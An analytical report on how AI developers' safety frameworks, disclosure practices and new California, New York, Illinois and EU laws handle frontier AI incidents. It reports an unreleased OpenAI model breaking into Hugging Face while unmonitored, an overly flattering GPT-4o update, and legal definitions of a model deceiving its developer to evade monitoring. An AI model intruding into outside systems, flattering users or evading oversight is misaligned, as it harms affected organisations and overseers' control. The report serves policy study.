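The public knows little about how Frontier Model Forum members use its information-sharing arrangement. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of safeguard-evading prompts, and that this had supported their efforts to improve security. It did not say how often members shared information, which companies contributed or which incidents were involved. *Frontier Model Forum*, an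 online article that cites Bloomberg, describes a specific use that emerged that April, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. Stopping such copying protects the companies' business as well as the public.

The Frontier Model Forum argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that this kind of exchange should stay separate from incident reporting, the formal notification of an authority after a defined event. It warned that companies would share less if sharing information triggered a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but keeping the two separate also means that five competitors could know about a security failure while the government and the people it affected did not.

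### What developers had promised

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for public commitments on incident reporting in November 2025.

| Company | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Pledge to notify a government | Public reports on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Yes, if a model needs stronger protection than the company's "ASL-2" standard | Regular |
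| OpenAI | None found | None found | Regular since February 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Aims to share information if a model's capabilities pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | One, in January 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None found | None on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

A company may have a policy that it has not published. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. It said it had used that ability when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. These arrangements help stop harm but don't commit OpenAI to telling anyone about it. The pledges by Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend on what a model can do, so a theft of research secrets would not trigger them.

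The institute found that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, were already subject to national reporting rules, but those rules mainly concern unlawful content rather than break-ins or catastrophic risks. Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific dangers, such as biological or cyber risks.

### Did customer data get better treatment?

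| Case | What was affected | Who first told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | Customers' data | OpenAI | Less than a week after the bug |
| Forum break-in | Research discussions | New York Times | About 15 months after staff heard |
| Mixpanel | Customers' data | OpenAI | 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery |
| GTG-1002 | Outside organisations, through misuse of Claude | Anthropic | About two months after detection |

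OpenAI disclosed both customer-data breaches faster and more fully than the theft of its research discussions. An obvious explanation is that general law already protected customer data. But there are only four cases, three of them from one company, and only one involves the theft of research secrets. The sample also leaves out any incidents that developers kept secret, which would strengthen the pattern if they were thefts of research and weaken it if they were breaches of customer data.

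The two cases from early 2023 make the best comparison because both happened at OpenAI at about the same time, but they differ in visibility as well as in the kind of data. ChatGPT users had seen strangers' chat titles on their own screens, so OpenAI could not have kept the bug secret, whereas nobody outside the company could see the forum break-in. The LLaMA leak suggests that visibility matters too, since Meta did not deny it even though the leaked file held model weights rather than customer data.

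The legal explanation also seems to account for only part of OpenAI's handling of the bug. Chiara notes that the company did not judge the risk to users to be high and regarded its public post as voluntary. But it missed notifications that the Italian and Korean authorities considered compulsory. A company concerned only with legal compliance would have taken more care to notify regulators and might have told the public less.

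OpenAI was open about breaches of customer data but said nothing publicly about a theft of its own secrets, which became public only because two people talked to a reporter. The evidence does not support a broader claim that developers hide failures involving their models, because Anthropic chose to publish a long report on how attackers had misused Claude in the GTG-1002 case. Two months is not obviously slow for an investigation of state espionage.

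## Company safety frameworks and how they turn test results into release decisions

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised at the White House to test new models before release, let outsiders do some of the testing, and publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model. The White House presented these promises as making products safe before the public got them. But the companies named no level of risk at which they would hold a model back, so a company could accurately report that a model was dangerous and still release it.

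Sixteen companies went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The UK government, which announced the pledge with South Korea, said this would apply "in the extreme". The promise covered development as well as release, so in principle it also applied to models used only inside the company. The companies still had to define the thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, before the next summit in early 2025. A company could therefore keep the promise without withholding any model if it set its thresholds high enough.

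Some signatories seem never to have published a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published one by late 2025. Ten of them are among the 16 original signatories named in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's list.

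### How OpenAI decides on a release

A safety framework is supposed to turn the Seoul promise into a procedure. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with three risks the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A break-in at a single payroll firm falls far below the severity threshold, but the ability to carry out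 such break-ins on a large scale does not.

Comparing with 2021 is a good choice because a fixed baseline also captures small increases that add up from one model to the next.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it performs in each tracked area. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, and they must consider that it may do worse in a test than in real use. If they cannot rule that out, OpenAI's policy is to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability instead of relying on the score.

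The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which considers whether the model has reached one of two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of danger with no real precedent.

| Tracked risk | High | Required at High | Critical |
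|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Helps an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
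| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automates AI research |

The requirements vary by area. A model that reached High only in self-improvement would need better protection against theft before its release, but no additional safeguards against misuse. Cybersecurity is the only area in which High also requires safeguards against the model itself, because a model that is good at breaking into computers might also get past the controls on its own behaviour.

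OpenAI may continue developing a model it rates High, but must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its policy is to "halt further development". That is a strong commitment, but OpenAI also decides what is good enough, so it controls when the halt ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical in September 2026, for its cybersecurity capabilities.

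If a model reaches High, staff write a safeguards report that explains how people could misuse the model, what protections OpenAI has added and how well they worked in tests. The advisory group reviews the report and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI then publishes a system card with the main results.

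The advisory group can object to a release but cannot stop it, and everyone with a vote works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The standard they apply is also loose. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it generally doesn't say how sure it must be that they do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the revision. The critique concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. That goes a little too far, since the framework does force OpenAI to run tests and write down its reasoning. Still, two careful people could read the same safeguards report and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

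### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

This is a reasonable way to handle an unclear test result because one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, some honest security researchers have to verify their identity or use a weaker model. If it wrongly treats the model as below High, criminals may get a tool that automates much of the work of breaking into computer systems.

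GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating led OpenAI to restrict some access to the model, but not to withhold it. Paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately in OpenAI's own coding products, where the company could monitor them closely, while API access came later. OpenAI also started a programme that gave verified security professionals fuller use of the model's cyber abilities, and it redirected some suspicious requests from other users to an older model.

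The release also showed that what a framework requires can depend on who interprets it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. It said the framework required them for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were required only if the model could also work for long periods without human direction, which its tests had not shown, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

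The text supports the watchdog more than OpenAI. The framework's list of required safeguards contains no such condition. Long-range autonomy comes up only in the neighbouring description of the risk, where OpenAI explains how a model with both abilities could undermine its controls. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because that combination is the main reason to have the safeguards at all. Still, a company that finds its own rule ambiguous on the first occasion it applies, and then adopts the less demanding reading, gives outsiders little reason to rely on the rule. (Whether this also broke California law is a separate matter, since the state now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.)

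### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have borrowed from one another. For example, OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

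| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who else can object or review | The board, which can reverse a decision | The board, a trust that helps choose it, staff through a complaints channel, and outside reviewers of some reports | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
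| What the company publishes | System cards | System cards, risk reports and a safety roadmap | Model cards and framework reports |
| Internal use | Counts at High in cybersecurity if large in scale, and always at Critical | Risk reports cover it in some cases | Counts for some abilities if large in scale |

Anthropic makes the most provision for objections. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has rules for choosing outside reviewers, what they may see and what their review must contain. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of this complaints procedure, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps because an employee may know only some of the facts and be reluctant to make a formal accusation. But neither outside reviewers nor employees can veto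 a release.

Google DeepMind's release decisions are harder to follow from outside. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a section on governance. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises other parts of the update, such as stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals. However, it calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

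The frameworks also cover different risks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. An unusually persuasive model could therefore have needed special safeguards at Google but not at OpenAI under this part of its framework.

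In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in the United States and Europe. OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, but the new framework rates harmful manipulation, a risk that the Preparedness Framework had dropped.

### Does internal use count?

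Safety frameworks were originally meant to check a model before the public could use it. That works poorly for a model that can do harm during testing or while the developer's own staff use it.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, extended the framework to some large-scale internal deployments but still tied the main risk assessment to a new model's first external deployment. It described its thresholds for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend) as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much of that risk was acceptable. Google could therefore have detected that a model was able to undermine human control without having a rule about what level of that risk was too high. Version 3.1 merged these thresholds with those for AI research.

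OpenAI's rules for using a model internally depend on the company recognising how capable the model is. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring that might have caught the model was not running on it because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, as the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then made such monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

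By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is an improvement because staff no longer get a new model by default. The advisory group and the board's committee remain the senior reviewers, though OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

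Anthropic took a different approach at the end of November, when it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. In the essay announcing the wait, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Two weeks is enough time to run more tests on a finished model, but probably not enough to fix a serious problem they reveal.

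### When a rival doesn't follow the rules

All three companies have given themselves some room to relax their safeguards if competitors don't adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on this adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

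The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk openly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

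These clauses apply the marginal-risk argument that Kapoor and colleagues made about open models. Companies also have a commercial reason to include them, since a company that holds back alone loses customers to a less careful competitor.

Such clauses can lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose OpenAI's protections stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose protections stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 90% and still be more careful than its rival. A third company with a similar clause, also starting at 99%, could then compare itself with both and drop to 85%. Dangerous requests would succeed ten times as often as before at OpenAI and 15 times as often at the third company, yet each could truthfully say that its protections were stronger than a competitor's.

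OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, when it has a strong commercial reason to say yes. The clause also brings back the moving baseline that OpenAI avoided when it chose to measure new risks against the tools of 2021. The most useful part of the clause is probably the promise to announce any adjustment, since outsiders could at least see that the rules had changed.

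### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the clearest promise to stop if its protections fell short. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. It grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level in place in time.

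Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do by itself, and the strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, nonbinding goals, and regular reports on its models' risks. Outside experts would review some of these reports.

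Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause and no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over other developers. An appendix on competitors instead describes narrower circumstances in which it would delay its work, chiefly when it has such a lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer quickly show that a model was safely below a threshold, but they did not prove that it was above one. (OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-5.3-Codex that month.) Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy. And one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, particularly security good enough to keep out the best state hackers.

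Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped and others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most capable models and influence how the industry treats them.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee argued that people who thought the company had irrevocably bound itself had misunderstood the policy. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. This is true, but Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment and benefited from the trust this created, so it is understandable that readers gave the commitment more weight than the exceptions.

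Critics saw the change as the loss of the one promise that could have required a major sacrifice from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risks are under control. He also objects that, to comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework that has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

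The condition about a lead is a particular weakness. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another and all have adopted Anthropic's rule. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe their next models are dangerous. The commitment applies only when one company is far ahead, which is when stopping would set it back least. It does little in a close race, the situation that originally worried people about AI development.

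Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern when Anthropic announced the new version. Fixed thresholds define when a company must act, whereas danger can rise gradually across periodic reports without any one of them causing alarm. He also thought the change reflected how badly methods for assessing risk were lagging behind the models, a problem that extends beyond Anthropic to the rest of the industry.

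Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei later announced, in November 2026, that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. No rule required the delay, and he said that no incident had prompted it. Amodei had also answered Calvin directly, citing, among other things, Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model and its support for California's SB 53.

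These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to make some sacrifices for safety. They don't replace the old pledge, which was meant to bind the company when it would rather not stop. But that pledge was never very binding, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. With the rewrite, Anthropic became more honest about this and probably began to publish more. The critics are still right that the rewrite reduced what outsiders can hold the company to.

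### Documents that came late

A system card is usually the only evidence the public has that a developer followed its framework before a release. In 2025, several system cards were published weeks late.

| Model or product | First public access | Safety document | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
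| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Gemini 2.5 Pro attracted the most criticism because it was Google's most capable model and scored above its rivals on many tests. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and had not published a model card because the release was experimental. But the public was already using the model, and calling the release experimental did not change the risk. The first card was short and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell whether the model had approached any of the framework's thresholds. Google later added a fuller account.

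In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises with this release. Google said it had kept them. Both positions are arguable because the companies promised to be transparent about their safety work but did not set a deadline for publishing each document. The White House promise of a report for every significant new release is easier to apply, and a report published three weeks after the release fits it poorly.

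OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The model may well have added little danger, since OpenAI already sold more capable ones. But under this reasoning, a developer can avoid publishing a card by deciding that a model is not a frontier model, and outsiders would need the evidence in the card to check that decision.

xAI was late with its framework as well as its model card. It published a draft in February 2025 and said that it would finish it within three months, but the final version did not appear until August, six weeks after Grok 4.

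A late card doesn't show that the tests were late or badly done. But until the card is published, customers and independent researchers have to take the developer's word that the tests happened. If a reader of the card then notices a problem with a hosted model, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. A late card would be much worse for an open-weight release, which the developer cannot withdraw.

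### Promises to disclose incidents

The frameworks mostly cover what a model could do, and much less what the company will tell people after something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute had already found this gap in 2025.

The newest editions of all three frameworks also appear to predate the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's took effect a few days before the intrusion, Google DeepMind's took effect in April, and OpenAI's dates from 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which went back to December 2023, because the framework no longer suited its models. One likely addition, described in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is written safety documentation that staff would have to complete before continuing a major training run. In late September, OpenAI was still working out how to codify this requirement.

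OpenAI made its promise about incidents in a separate document, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September with six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had often waited until it had several cases to report together or a new system card to put them in.

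Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They assign each case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI needs little further investigation and aims to publish within six business days.
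- **Minor investigation:** the case needs more technical review, and OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Large investigation:** the case is complex and may require OpenAI to notify other organisations or carry out a wider safety review. It has no fixed timetable.

For the simpler cases, this is a clear improvement on anything OpenAI had promised before. OpenAI has committed to publishing even when it has not yet solved the underlying problem. It also says it is working with others on more objective criteria and on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

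The weakness is in the last track, which sets no deadline for complex incidents. An incident that harms another organisation is more likely to be complex than one that stays inside OpenAI, so the track sets no deadline for the cases in which outsiders most need a quick warning. OpenAI could have left the date of its full public report open and still set a short deadline for telling the victim. OpenAI itself said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone into this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

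## The first laws that require incident reports, 2024 to 2026

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. China's rule mainly covered illegal content. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, all of which draw substantially on a California bill that failed.

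### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an independent firm to audit them every year. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

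Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. An event would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The incidents listed in the bill were the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

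The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill as a bare minimum. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law would slow innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, worried that the original developer of an open model might be held responsible for what others did with a modified copy.

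Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a better argument against the bill's limits on release than against its incident reporting requirement. A duty to report stolen weights places little burden on a developer if nobody steals them, and if small models are also dangerous, the obvious remedy is to extend the duty to them.

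Newsom then convened a group of experts co-led by Li. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It favoured mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, who see problems that developers miss. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these ideas. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* fairly called it a weaker sequel to SB 1047, since SB 53 has no mandatory audits and does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

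### What California counts as an incident

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted a size threshold after all. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained or started training a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must report incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

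The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

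A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

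These conditions exclude many incidents. If a criminal group steals the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone is injured as a result. That might take a year, and by then the group could have sold many copies. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days.

The first three definitions don't cover the hypothetical break-in at the payroll firm either, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. This gap became a practical problem in 2026, when developers' own models entered other organisations' systems.

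The fourth definition might apply if the model had also hidden its activity from the developer. The fact that this happened during a security exercise probably wouldn't exempt it, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. An exercise that tests whether a model can break into a computer isn't designed to make it deceive the people running the test. The developer would have a stronger argument that the last condition wasn't met, since the law doesn't explain what demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

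### How reporting works in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. The form requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. The public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both groups to the same online portal.

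If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident require harm to have already happened, so a developer that learns someone is about to use its stolen weights in an attack has no duty under this clause to warn anyone.

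The public can't obtain SB 53 incident reports through a public-records request. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered, and it doesn't list private companies among the recipients of the reports.

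SB 53 also makes some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. A model card published three weeks after release, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now miss the legal deadline. This duty doesn't cover internal deployment, but large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule".

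The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and far less for most of the companies in question.

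The whistleblower rules may matter more than the fine, because outsiders who suspect an unreported incident cannot check. A developer must not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

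SB 53 protects employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, it defines those incidents more broadly than in its reporting rules and includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage. The broader definition protects more employees but doesn't require the company to report more. The new protections don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the public learned of the break-in at OpenAI's forum.

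### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's SB 53. The version the legislature first passed had a definition of an incident similar to SB 1047's, so stolen weights or failed controls could count before anyone was hurt. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same four definitions as SB 53, including the injury conditions. The final version also omits independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Maximum fines fell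 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

New York kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point improves on California's "discovering", because a company can't postpone it by delaying its conclusions. Suppose a model has injured someone, an engineer reads logs on 10 April that plainly identify the model as the cause, and the company confirms this on 20 April. New York's deadline would be 13 April.

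New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has more authority than its Californian counterpart because it must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. It can also consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). New York could therefore require more than California's short form without passing another law. Like California's, the reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2028.

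Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of the same template, and all three define a critical safety incident the same way. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, the official who can sue a developer.

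The main addition in Illinois is the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could ask to see how it classified the events it chose not to report. The California and New York laws don't give outsiders that opportunity.

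Illinois also protects whistleblowers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later.

### The European Union's graded deadlines

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

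A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following: a person's death or serious harm to their health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. This reaches much further than the state laws. Damage worth a few million euros could qualify, and so could discrimination. Wei and Heim point out that most industries' reporting systems don't combine safety and rights in this way. (Their own discussion of the Act is about Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants.)

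"Without undue delay" isn't a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the numbers, which depend on the harm:

| What the incident leads to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
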